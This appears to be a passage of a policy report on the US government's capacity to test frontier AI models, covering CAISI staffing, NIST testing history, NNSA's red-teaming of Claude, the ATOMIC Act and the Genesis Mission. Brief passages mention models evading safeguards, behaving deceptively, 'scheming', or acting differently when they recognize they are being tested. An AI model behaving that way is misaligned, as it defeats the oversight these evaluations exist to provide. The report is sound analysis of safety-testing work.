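Most of these programs train people to modernize government technology. LawAI found that the Tech Force's published project list covers AI implementation, application development, data modernization and digital services, but doesn't mention evaluating frontier models. Fellows on such projects learn how agencies buy software, why old databases fail and how to get a system approved. This prepares them well to decide whether an agency should deploy a model, but much less well to test whether it can design a pathogen.

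The U.S. Digital Corps, a program for entry-level technologists that began in 2021, shows the same pattern. Its *Celebrating largest ever Digital Corps graduating cohort* describes fellows who built a public dashboard on organ transplants, after which fewer organs went to patients out of turn. Fellows also led the first transfer of critical patient safety data from contractors' systems to the government's own. Both projects left the government with something lasting, but neither is much use for testing a chatbot. Kupor told the graduates in July 2026 that the government "has starved for talent" (Robles 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*).

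The Presidential Innovation Fellows program takes more experienced people, but only a few. Nextgov's *GSA announces latest cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows* (2026) reports that 17 technologists went to 10 agencies for a year.

CAISI's vacancies are a better guide to which skills carry over. For one cyber post, NIST wanted someone who could connect a model's hacking ability to the methods of real adversaries, from finding a vulnerability to building a working attack. An NSA analyst could learn much of that on the job, but a university computer scientist probably could not. For a biology post, NIST wanted someone to adapt biological AI models, build software for testing them and measure the uncertainty in the results. An FDA statistician or an academic biologist who writes code might qualify, while a laboratory scientist who has long worked with dangerous pathogens but cannot program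 might not. Mission agencies therefore produce many candidates for the cyber post, but universities produce candidates for the biology post just as well.

### Moves into and out of frontier testing

A few senior people have moved from mission programs to the center. Before he directed CAISI, Chris Fall led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and was acting head of its advanced research agency, ARPA-E, according to *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*, a Ukrainian news report (Sizov, 2026). He had earlier worked at the Office of Naval Research. In April 2024, the Commerce Department named Adam Russell the AI Safety Institute's chief vision officer. Russell had managed research programs at DARPA and at its counterpart for the intelligence agencies. Both men had experience running federal research, which is different from carrying out the tests.

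The center's best-known technical leaders came from AI companies. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, led work on model alignment at OpenAI, and Collin Burns, briefly its director, came from Anthropic. Transformer calls the center's technical talent some of the strongest in Washington but reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has more than three times as many staff.

Public records do not show how many CAISI technical staff came from mission programs and how many came from AI laboratories or universities. The center does not publish a headcount or a list of its employees' previous jobs. The four people above are all leaders, so they are a poor sample of the engineers who build and run the tests.

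Experts from mission agencies more often contribute without changing jobs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists TRAINS Taskforce members from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. They keep their posts, clearances and pay, which removes most of the obstacles described above. The center also accepts guest researchers, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. Under both arrangements, however, the expert's own employer decides how much time to spare.

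ABC News reported in November that the center had also lost staff, but gave no number. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. In October 2026 the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Three senior people are a large loss for a center that can afford a few dozen staff, particularly when it isn't hiring replacements.

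The Tech Force expects its people to leave. Companies such as Oracle, Palantir and Meta plan to lend it employees and guarantee them their old jobs afterwards, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. Partner companies also agree to consider other fellows for jobs when they finish. The partners include OpenAI and xAI, so some engineers the government trains may later work for developers it tests. The government would keep the tools these engineers built but lose their judgment, although their understanding of how agencies work might make their employers easier to deal with.

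Federal ethics rules require company employees to take unpaid leave or resign before joining the government, and bar them from working on matters that could unduly benefit them financially. Many have been granted company shares that they will receive only years later. LawAI expects agencies to review those grants case by case. The problem is most serious for senior managers, who have the most money at stake and would be among the most useful people for frontier testing.

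LawAI suggests that the president keep more of the benefit by giving fellows "non-competitive eligibility", which would let agencies hire them into ordinary federal jobs without an open competition for up to three years after they finish. Former Peace Corps volunteers already get this. A fellow could then spend two years at an AI company and return to government with more recent knowledge of frontier models than colleagues who had stayed.

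### Training people or competing for them

Some evidence supports the claim that mission programs train a reusable workforce, mostly for people with clearances and knowledge of real threats. The figures for the talent surge and the Tech Force do little to support it, because they only count people who entered government. Even getting people into government can be difficult. LawAI reports that, on average over ten years, about half of the finalists for the Presidential Management Fellows program, an earlier program for graduates of many disciplines, never got a federal job. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, and hiring took so long that some candidates may have gone elsewhere.

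Research on the federal workforce rarely examines directly whether mission-driven AI programs build the capacity to oversee frontier AI. Brookings studied how agencies adopt AI, using their lists of AI uses from 2023 to 2025, federal jobs data, official memoranda, public submissions, and interviews with current and former technologists from eight agencies. It found that a shortage of skilled staff, procurement problems, and a risk-averse culture slow adoption. These sources suit a study of agencies, but showing whether people trained at one agency later tested models for another would require employment records that follow individuals.

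The rival claim, that programs compete for the same few people, is more plausible for some jobs than for others. LawAI warned that agencies might waste time pursuing the same Tech Force candidates because they recruit from shared announcements, and suggested a matching system like the one that places American medical graduates in hospitals. The thousands of applicants in 2024 suggest that enough capable software engineers want to work in government. Experienced frontier evaluators are far scarcer, but evidence from Kratsios and FAS suggests that AI companies compete for them far more than other agencies do. A Pentagon program that hires hundreds of engineers therefore probably takes few people whom CAISI would otherwise have hired, especially while CAISI has no vacancies.

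LawAI argues that the Tech Force could add model evaluation to its projects, which might also attract better applicants. If 25 of the 500 engineers now at work did this for CAISI, the center would gain more than half as many people as its whole budget can support. But agencies pay for their own fellows, and at IFP's rate of $350,000 each, 25 would cost about $8.8 million a year. CAISI could afford them only if other agencies hired and lent them.

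## Test methods at NIST that began with other agencies' needs

NIST has the government's longest record of turning one agency's problem into a test that others can use. Since the late 1980s, defense, intelligence and law enforcement agencies have paid it to run recurring tests of software they were funding or hoped to buy.

| Test | Early sponsor | How NIST scored it |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, from the late 1980s | DARPA | Wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken |
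| Text retrieval, from 1992 | DARPA | Share of relevant documents found, and how high they ranked |
| Face recognition, from 2000 | Defense Department's counterdrug office | Missed matches and false matches |
| Machine translation, from 2001 | DARPA | Overlap with human translations |
| Fingerprint matching, from 2003 | Justice Department | Missed matches and false matches |

The sponsoring agencies needed an evaluator with no product to sell. DARPA often pays several teams to work on the same problem, and a team that picks its own test will tend to pick one that suits its system.

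### How a text retrieval test worked

The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) tests software that searches large collections of documents. NIST later hired the research institute RTI International to assess what TREC had cost and achieved. The resulting report, *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010), traces TREC to a request from Charles Wayne of DARPA, who wanted a large test collection for the agency's TIPSTER program. Donna Harman, a NIST researcher, built the collection with DARPA's money, then persuaded DARPA to release it to the public and let any research group come to a workshop and compare results. If DARPA had refused, TREC might have remained a private tool for its contractors.

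The first TREC, in 1992, used about 750,000 documents. The largest collection in common use before then held about 12,000. Nobody could read all 750,000 to find the right answers, so NIST had the competing systems narrow the search. Ellen Voorhees, a NIST scientist, describes TREC's yearly cycle in *Using Challenge Problems to Drive Technology*.

1. Assessors at NIST write a set of topics, each describing something a person might want to find.
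2. Participants run their own software on the topics and send back a ranked list of the best 1,000 documents for each.
3. NIST pools documents from all the submissions, removes duplicates and has the assessors judge whether each one is relevant.
4. NIST scores every system against those judgments.
5. The participants meet to discuss what worked.

The assessors made their judgments after the systems had run, so there was no answer key to leak. The method needs many different participants because a pool from one company's software would mostly contain the kinds of documents that software is good at finding. For this reason, Voorhees says no single organization could build a test set of the same quality.

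The two basic scores are precision, the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall, the share of relevant documents that are retrieved. A system can raise its recall by returning more documents, but its precision will usually fall. TREC's best-known score, average precision, combines the two. If a topic has three relevant documents and a system ranks them first, third and sixth, precision at those points is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, and the average of the three is 0.72. NIST then averages this score over all the topics.

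People often disagree about whether a document is relevant, so Voorhees rescored the search systems using different assessors' judgments. The scores changed, but the ranking of the systems barely did. Frontier evaluators who ask experts to grade a model's written answers also face disagreement among graders and can use the same check.

The effectiveness of SMART, a search system developed at Cornell University, doubled in about six years. Researchers ran each year's version on the same collections, so easier questions cannot explain the gains.

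Companies and a court found uses for the results. IBM's researchers wrote that what they learned at TREC had helped improve the company's products. In *Victor Stanley v. Creative Pipe*, a dispute over electronic records, Magistrate Judge Paul Grimm wrote that TREC's legal track could be expected to identify reliable search methods, and that using those methods would support a party's claim that it had searched its files reasonably. A voluntary test can therefore influence conduct without a regulator if judges treat the use of its methods as evidence of reasonable care.

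From 1991 through 2009, TREC cost $29 million in 2009 dollars, or about $1.5 million a year. Even after adjusting for inflation, those 19 years cost less than two years of the test-building and standards work that IFP proposes for CAISI. Rowe and colleagues estimated that each dollar produced $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits for search researchers. The lower figure covers only organizations that answered their survey, and the higher one extends those answers to the rest of the field.

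These estimates are less certain than they look because they rest on researchers' own judgments of what TREC was worth to them, and 91 of the 93 American respondents had used its test collections. The respondents' estimate that TREC accounted for 32% of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009 is an informed guess. The study is more convincing on whether TREC would have existed without government money. It found that no other organization, American or foreign, was working on the lack of large test collections and common scoring methods.

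TREC also outlived TIPSTER, the program that paid for it, which ended in 1998. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, praised TREC for reviving research on search but told the RTI team that its influence on web search had weakened from the early 2000s, when its collections became smaller than those search companies used. CAISI could have the same trouble with frontier models, whose developers have far more data and computing than it does.

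### Face recognition and sealed data

TREC participants run the software themselves, whereas developers in NIST's face recognition tests submit their software to NIST. According to NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*, a developer signs an agreement, wraps its software in a standard interface, checks it with a validation package, then encrypts it and sends NIST a link. Entry is free and open to developers worldwide.

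NIST runs the software on images that the developer has never seen, which NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) 2006* calls "sequestered data". The software gives each pair of photos a similarity score, and NIST sets the threshold for a match so that the software wrongly matches two strangers at a fixed low rate, such as one in a million comparisons. NIST then reports how often the software misses a true match. Keeping the rate of false matches the same for every developer makes their rates of missed matches comparable, since a developer could otherwise miss fewer matches by setting a looser threshold.

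In NIST's face recognition tests, with false matches held to one in a thousand, the best systems missed 79% of true matches in 1993, 20% in 2002 and 1% in 2006. The tests were occasional until 2017, when NIST began accepting software at any time. The ongoing test also measures speed, memory use and storage, according to Biometric Update's *NIST to launch ongoing face recognition vendor test*. Each developer may now send one submission every four months. New companies still enter, including Iris ID, as Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported in 2026.

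Developers use the published rankings to sell to the government. The American company ROC cited its ranking in a press release that presented its software as suitable for defense and public safety agencies (ROC, 2025). The tests also produced unwelcome findings in December 2019, when NIST reported that many of the nearly 200 algorithms it tested wrongly matched photos of different Asian or African American people 10 to 100 times as often as photos of different white people. A police force or border agency was unlikely to have found this alone, because the comparison required millions of photos and the cooperation of about a hundred competing developers.

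### People and methods in the AI Safety Institute

Elham Tabassi is the clearest documented link between these tests and the AI Safety Institute. She was the main designer of NIST's fingerprint image quality software, which predicts whether a print is good enough to match. She later led the work on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and in February 2024 she became the institute's chief technology officer. Other NIST testers probably helped the institute, but most of the testing groups stayed in NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, outside the institute.

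The framework draws less on the tests. Congress ordered it in a law enacted in early 2021, and NIST published it in January 2023 as a voluntary guide. It sorts an organization's work on AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure," it recommends regular assessment by people who did not build the system, a practice NIST has followed for decades. But the framework contains no tests and sets no passing scores, so officials cannot determine from it whether a particular model is dangerous.

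Alongside the institute, NIST also launched two testing efforts in 2024. One was ARIA, a program that studies how AI affects people in realistic use, and the other was a challenge on generative AI. That year it released Dioptra, free software for measuring how much an attack degrades an AI system. The institute published its draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models the same day as Dioptra.

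Blind testing on withheld data is common in machine learning, and Burns, Christiano and others who came from AI companies would have known about it without NIST's help. The resemblance between the old tests and CAISI's evaluations is therefore weak evidence that the old tests shaped the new ones. But the government did start with an agency that companies already trusted with unreleased software and whose measurements they accepted. CAISI now also has an agreement to help evaluate models for federal purchasing, according to NIST.

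### The AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026 NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division applied the sealed-data approach to general AI models. In its road map for the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), NIST (2026) invites two kinds of participants. Data providers submit a task and, for models to perform it on, a dataset that nobody else can see. Model providers submit a model, and NIST runs it on every suitable task and publishes the scores with measures of their uncertainty.

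This design could make mission programs much more useful to other agencies. An agency could have leading models tested on its sensitive records without giving the records to the developers or building its own testing system. NIST's centers for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure joined the largest mission program, the Genesis Mission, in August (NIST, 2026).

AITE is still small. It opened with three tests and results from one model, although NIST hopes eventually to have hundreds of tests. The first tasks are for models that interpret images, and they involve controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), reviewing human genetic variants and recognizing public safety events in video. None of these tasks measures whether a model could help someone carry out an attack, although Defense One (2026) described AITE as focused on model safety. The system protects data as controlled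 unclassified information, so it cannot hold classified weapons knowledge.

NIST's *AITE FAQ* warns that scores on the current tasks "should not be expected to be similar to new data and tasks". It suggests that some generalization may become possible once AITE has many datasets. Officials need that kind of generalization to learn what an attacker could do with a frontier model.

### Statistics for model tests

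NIST AI 800-3, a guide to the statistics of language model evaluations, explains why a score may not generalize. According to ExecutiveGov, it distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on one fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its expected performance on the wider population of similar questions.

Suppose a model attempts 100 questions ten times each, always getting the same 70 right and the other 30 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is 70% with no uncertainty, because further attempts would give the same result. Its generalized accuracy is much less certain. If the 100 questions are a random sample of a larger population, the standard error is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100, or about 4.6 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 61% to 79%. An evaluator who treated the 1,000 attempts as 1,000 separate questions would report a range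 of about 67% to 73%, which is far too narrow.

The guide recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. In a simple version, the log-odds that model *i* answers question *j* correctly are *a<sub>i</sub>* + *b<sub>j</sub>*, where *a<sub>i</sub>* is the model's ability and *b<sub>j</sub>* is how easy the question is. The evaluator treats the *b* values as draws from a bell curve. The estimates also show which questions are unusually hard, so the evaluator can check them for faults.

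TREC researchers had a similar problem because a system's score depends heavily on which topics the assessors happen to choose. NIST's long experience with such data probably helped, but the guide's public summaries don't document the connection. The method assumes that the questions resemble a random sample. A frontier test of 100 hacking problems usually consists of whatever its developers could find or write, so the calculated range can leave out the largest source of error.

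NIST considers the practice of testing language models unsettled. In early 2026, almost four decades after NIST's first speech tests, CAISI asked for comments on a draft guide to automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

### Measuring what a model adds to a person

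NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a draft guide for comment on November 24, with comments due February 22, 2027. Uplift studies compare people, whereas most of NIST's older tests compared machines. NIST's closest precedent is probably TREC's interactive track, which studied people searching with the help of software. Uplift studies usually use randomized trials, a design that came from medicine and other fields.

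Small studies of uplift can give imprecise estimates. Suppose 40 volunteers attempt a laboratory task with a model and 40 attempt it without one, and 16 succeed with the model and 8 without it. The estimated uplift is 20 percentage points, but the standard error is 10 points, so the data are consistent with almost no uplift and with nearly 40 points. Halving the standard error would take four times as many volunteers, and people with the right training are scarce.

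Larger samples would not solve every problem. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 practitioners about where randomized trials fit frontier AI badly. Models change during a study, and participants get better at using them. The comparison group also changes, because people "without the model" may have other AI tools at home or work. If those tools improve, measured uplift can fall even though the new model is as dangerous as before, which would mislead an official who cares about total risk.

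### Where the old tests do not fit

Some of NIST's earlier tests had no single right answer. Two photos either show the same person or they don't, but a sentence has many good translations, and TREC's assessors disagreed about relevance. NIST dealt with this by agreeing on imperfect scores that still ranked systems consistently. Unlike tests of frontier models, though, each of these tests had a fixed task. A face recognition program compares faces, so its buyer knows what to measure. A frontier model can write code, advise on chemistry and run other software, and the dangerous use may be one that the testers did not think of. Ranking models is also not enough for an official deciding whether one is safe to release, since the least dangerous of five models could still be too dangerous.

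Sealed data prevent a model from memorizing the answers, but they don't help if the model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves differently, which no face recognition program does. The test computer may also need protection from the model. CAISI has published practices for responding to incidents during training and evaluation, which NIST's fingerprint testers never had to consider.

Tests of frontier AI can also go out of date faster. NIST could usefully reuse one TREC collection for years, while some cyber tests have become too easy for the best models within months. The four-month limit on face recognition submissions would be hard to apply to frontier models. Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and GLM-5.3 on August 14, 59 days later.

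The greatest practical obstacle may be who holds the model. Face recognition companies send NIST software that it can run on its own machines as often as it likes. Developers of the leading closed models usually keep the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and let testers send requests to it, so the developers can see some of what the testers ask. CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for analyzing data without revealing it. Such tools might let developers keep their weights secret and testers keep their questions secret.

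Open-weight models, which anyone can download, fit NIST's older approach much better. CAISI can run DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models on its own computers without the developers' consent. It has also kept publishing assessments of Chinese models, including GLM-5.3, since the administration restricted publication in June. This approach therefore works best on Chinese models that are some months behind the American frontier.

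## Energy Department laboratories: weapons science, biology and computing

NIST can keep its test data secret by never sending them to the developer. A test of nuclear weapons knowledge needs more protection because the correct answers are government secrets.

### Why the graders need clearances

Federal law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as "restricted data", which is classified from the moment someone works it out, even if that person has never seen a government document. A private evaluator who asks a model about weapon design has no reliable way to check the reply, so she may dismiss a dangerous answer as wrong or take a confident error for a dangerous answer. If she confirmed that an answer was right, she would be holding classified information without permission.

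The people who can grade such answers work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's warheads, and for its weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. The United States has not conducted a nuclear explosive test since 1992. According to GAO, NNSA relies instead on unique research facilities and a highly skilled workforce to judge how the warheads would perform. Scientists who do this work know which details matter and which mistakes would make a design fail. They learned this from the weapons program, which long predates concerns about chatbots.

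### Testing Claude on a classified system

In April 2024, NNSA experts began "red-teaming" Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, or trying to get dangerous help from the model. They worked in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in such an environment. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the pilot later included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and would run until February 2025.

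The arrangement let NNSA's staff ask frank questions without typing them into an ordinary commercial service, and it let Anthropic learn about a danger that it could hardly investigate alone. The work has since become a standing role. The Department of Energy states in *AI*, a web page on national security, that, through NNSA, it leads the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk. The department also belongs to the TRAINS Taskforce.

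### The nuclear classifier

On August 21, 2025, after a year of these tests, Anthropic announced a classifier it had built with NNSA and the laboratories, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The classifier is a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless, as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic says the two sides built it without exchanging secrets.

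1. NNSA drew on its red-teaming to write a list of indicators that separate conversations about weapons development from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic generated artificial test prompts from examples that NNSA supplied, so that nobody had to hand over users' conversations. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.
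4. NNSA checked whether the classifier had labeled the prompts correctly. Anthropic then refined it, and they repeated the cycle.

In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Every error was therefore a missed harmful prompt. These misses made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful (3.8 ÷ 5.2). If there were 300 prompts, about 220 were harmful and 80 harmless.

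Flagging none of 80 harmless prompts is weak evidence that a classifier rarely raises false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would still have about a 45% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. In real use, a 1% rate could make most flags wrong. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of a million conversations on nuclear subjects are dangerous. The classifier would catch about 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be right.

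The classifier raised some false alarms after Anthropic deployed it on a percentage of Claude's traffic. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing events. A second tool, which summarizes groups of flagged conversations, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members did not know it was running. Anthropic reported these results about its own product, although NNSA had checked the labels in the earlier test.

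The classifier is one of the clearest documented cases of carry-over. NNSA used knowledge that could not leave the government to change how a frontier developer monitors its product, and it needed no legal power to do so. Anthropic also promised to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, so that other developers could copy it. The classifier can't help when people run open-weight models on their own computers, because no company monitors those conversations.

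### Biological risk

The department also coordinates assessments of chemical and biological threats across the government, according to its national security page. The laboratories have less of an advantage in biology than in nuclear weapons, because much of the relevant knowledge is in published journals, and universities and companies employ thousands of people who could judge a model's answer. The laboratories do add classified information about real threats and facilities for closely controlled experiments.

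In July 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos announced a joint study using those facilities. People with different levels of experience were to carry out ordinary laboratory tasks, such as growing cells, with help from GPT-4o, a model that could respond to speech and images. The tasks were safe stand-ins for dangerous ones. Most earlier tests had graded written answers, which show whether a model can describe a procedure correctly but not whether it can guide a beginner through the physical work when something goes wrong.

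The announcement described the study's design before there were any results. The study had the same sample-size problem as other uplift studies, and OpenAI was a partner in testing its own model. GPT-4o was already on sale, so Los Alamos could in principle have run the experiment without OpenAI's help, which would be hard to do with an unreleased model.

### A bill to give the tests a legal basis

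NNSA tests American companies' models with the companies' consent. A bill introduced in the House on July 27, 2026 would change that. The U.S. Congress' *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, would direct NNSA to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation Program. Its sponsors are Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat.

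The ATOMIC Act would require covered developers to provide secure access and technical information, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026). The program would last seven years and send Congress a first report within a year. It would test whether models produce sensitive nuclear information, get around their safeguards or behave deceptively. Deseret News (2026) reports that an "AI nuclear incident" would include generating restricted data, unlawfully helping someone develop or acquire a nuclear weapon, and "scheming behavior" involving weapons, materials or facilities.

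The bill would apply to developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Deseret News reports a second threshold, for models, of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations per second in training. No computer comes near that speed, so the figure only makes sense as the total number of calculations. Such a threshold misses any model that reaches the same ability with less computing.

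Andrew Caprio, who works for Maloy, argued that testing the largest companies' models would in effect cover smaller ones, since many developers train their models on existing models' answers. This is only partly right, because a model trained this way can pick up much of the original's ability without its safeguards. Testing the original therefore gives little evidence of what the copy will refuse to do.

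Caprio also told Deseret News that the bill is "not putting guardrails" on AI and that those decisions would come later. The ATOMIC Act would therefore give the government more access to models and more ability to test them, but no new power to stop a release. The bill went to the House Science Committee and lapses when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department's largest AI program, the Genesis Mission, aims instead to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, according to the department's program website, *Genesis Mission*. In the order that launched the program, Trump compared it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science and a former IBM research executive, runs the program.

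The Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) contains the text of the order. It names the program's experimentation platform the American Science and Security Platform and tells the Energy Secretary to equip it with AI agents, specialized models and automated laboratories. The Secretary had 60 days to propose at least 20 challenges for the program and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. The department published 26 challenges on February 12, 2026, according to Zhang (2026), in *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*. The order required the list to cover six fields:

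- advanced manufacturing
- biotechnology
- critical materials
- nuclear fission and fusion
- quantum information
- semiconductors

#### Money

The program's budget is hard to determine. In February, Gil declined to tell a reporter what the whole program would cost (FedScoop, *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, 2026), and the public figures come from several announcements.

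| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $150 million | Money from Congress, through 2026, for the laboratories to build AI models with industry |
| December 2025 | $320 million | AI-for-science projects, largely at the laboratories |
| July 2026 | $5 billion | White House plan for Genesis across several agencies |
| July 2026 | $250 million | Awards to the first 278 research teams |
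| October 2026 | $159 million | Awards to 12 larger projects |
| October 2026 | $2.4 billion | AI tools and computing credits from 11 companies |

Some of these sums probably overlap, so adding them would overstate the total. The December figure comes from *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025), and the $5 billion figure comes from *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026). The smallest amount in the table is ten times CAISI's fiscal 2026 budget.

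The October awards brought the first year's total to 297 projects. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists among the winners a simulation of a fusion device, a database of RNA structures and software for running particle accelerators.

#### Partners

The Department of Energy lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI among the program's partners. Anthropic is not on that list, but in October it joined Google, OpenAI and others in committing resources to the Genesis Mission Consortium, which brings companies, universities and laboratories together. Every developer that has a testing agreement with CAISI therefore also supports Genesis.

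Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. OpenAI's pledge is more than 13 times CAISI's annual budget, though credits cost a company less to provide than their face value. Research teams applying for the larger grants needed a private partner. Companies took part in more of the first 278 awards than universities, national laboratories or nonprofits did.

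Two NIST centers joined Genesis in August under a memorandum of understanding with the department's Office of Science, according to NIST. The agreement does not run through CAISI.

#### The platform

The department showed the platform at a Washington conference on July 22, 2026, after several delays and false starts but still 30 days before the order's deadline. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reported that the audience watched a recorded video, which disappointed some attendees. The 278 teams, from 342 institutions, were to get access afterwards.

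Two of the platform's features could help people who test frontier models. The Model Access Gateway lets researchers use a commercial model of their choice without a separate purchase. A single sign-on lets people from different laboratories, agencies and companies use one system, and setting this up took staff months of technical and administrative work. CAISI could benefit from the same arrangement, because testers from several agencies often struggle to get onto the same system. The gateway would not be enough for a full safety test, because it gives scientists ordinary access and testers need access with reduced safeguards.

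### No duty to test frontier models

The order that created Genesis does not require anyone to test a frontier model for danger. Its "Evaluation and Reporting" section requires the Secretary to report each year on the program's own progress, covering whether the platform works, how far the laboratories have joined it, who uses it, what research it has produced and how the partnerships with companies are going. The order's security rules cover data, cybersecurity and the vetting of people who want access, but not whether a partner's model could help someone build a weapon.

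The consortium comes closest to such a duty. One of its working groups covers "AI model development and validation", according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026). In science, validation usually means checking a model's predictions against experiments. The consortium's members direct the working groups, so a group that took up the safety of frontier models would include those models' developers.

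Gil told FedScoop in February that Genesis teams use the most powerful AI both to simulate attacks on their own platform and to improve its defenses, then try again. This is good practice for the kind of cyber testing that the NSA now leads, and the staff who do it could probably move to that work with little training. The order also calls for fellowships that place researchers at the laboratories and teach them to use AI for science. Fellows will learn a great deal about what frontier models get wrong in their fields, which is useful background for a tester, but nobody is training them to look for misuse.

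### Who controls the computers

The laboratories have more computing than any other civilian part of the government. In the November 2025 TOP500 ranking, they had the world's three fastest supercomputers: El Capitan at Livermore (about 1.8 billion billion calculations a second), Frontier at Oak Ridge (about 1.35) and Aurora at Argonne (about 1.0). Testing a finished model takes a tiny fraction of that capacity, since most of the computing for a model goes into training. It is harder to find a machine that is secure enough and whose owner will let testers use it.

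NNSA (2025) announced in August that Venado, a smaller machine at Los Alamos, had moved to a classified network that year and then begun running OpenAI's reasoning models on its own processors. Such an arrangement would let testers of closed models keep their questions, even classified ones, from the developer. NNSA set it up to speed up national security research, so testing would be a second use.

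NNSA decides who may use El Capitan and Venado, within limits that Congress set in December 2025. Under the U.S. Code's *Appropriate scoping of artificial intelligence research within the administration* (2025), NNSA may spend its AI money, including money for computers, only on its nuclear security missions. Other agencies may use its resources for national security AI work if they pay the full cost, including electricity and other utilities, and do not interfere with the laboratories' nuclear work. Testing a chatbot's knowledge of nuclear weapons should fit within NNSA's mission. CAISI would have to pay to run a biology test on one of these machines, out of a budget that covers a few dozen people.

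The Frontier and Aurora supercomputers belong to the Office of Science, which awards most of their computing time through competitions among scientists. The Energy Secretary runs the Genesis platform, and under the order, participating agencies are to use it for research on the official challenges. A test of a frontier model would need either to be on the list of challenges, which the Secretary reviews every year, or to get special permission. Michael Kratsios could help with either, since he has general leadership of Genesis under the order and the CAISI officials bound for the White House would report partly to him.

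A laboratory can have fast computers and still not be ready to test models on them. NNSA has the most important classified knowledge about model risk, but it had the same trouble as everyone else in finding a suitable place to test. It wrote in its proposal to the Technology Modernization Fund that limited AI infrastructure "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats". The fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* reports that NNSA was awarded $28.4 million and that the project began in December 2025. The money must also cover wildfire tracking and a radiation assessment tool. So far the fund has committed $7.8 million, or 27%.

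### Partners and examiners

The laboratories' nuclear testing is strong evidence that mission agencies hold expertise found nowhere else. No company, university or private evaluator could have written NNSA's list of indicators, and CAISI would have needed years of weapons work to write it. Little of the credit belongs to Genesis, because NNSA began testing Claude 19 months before Trump launched Genesis, and the classifier was running three months before the launch.

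The case against relying on the Energy Department is that it increasingly needs the companies it would have to judge. Research teams are building their projects on commercial models with donated credits. If a laboratory reported that one of those models was too dangerous to release, it would embarrass a partner and might disrupt the department's own research. The Secretary must also report to the President every year on how the partnerships are going. Under this pressure, even an official who hid nothing could be a poor examiner by giving a partner the benefit of the doubt on a borderline result.

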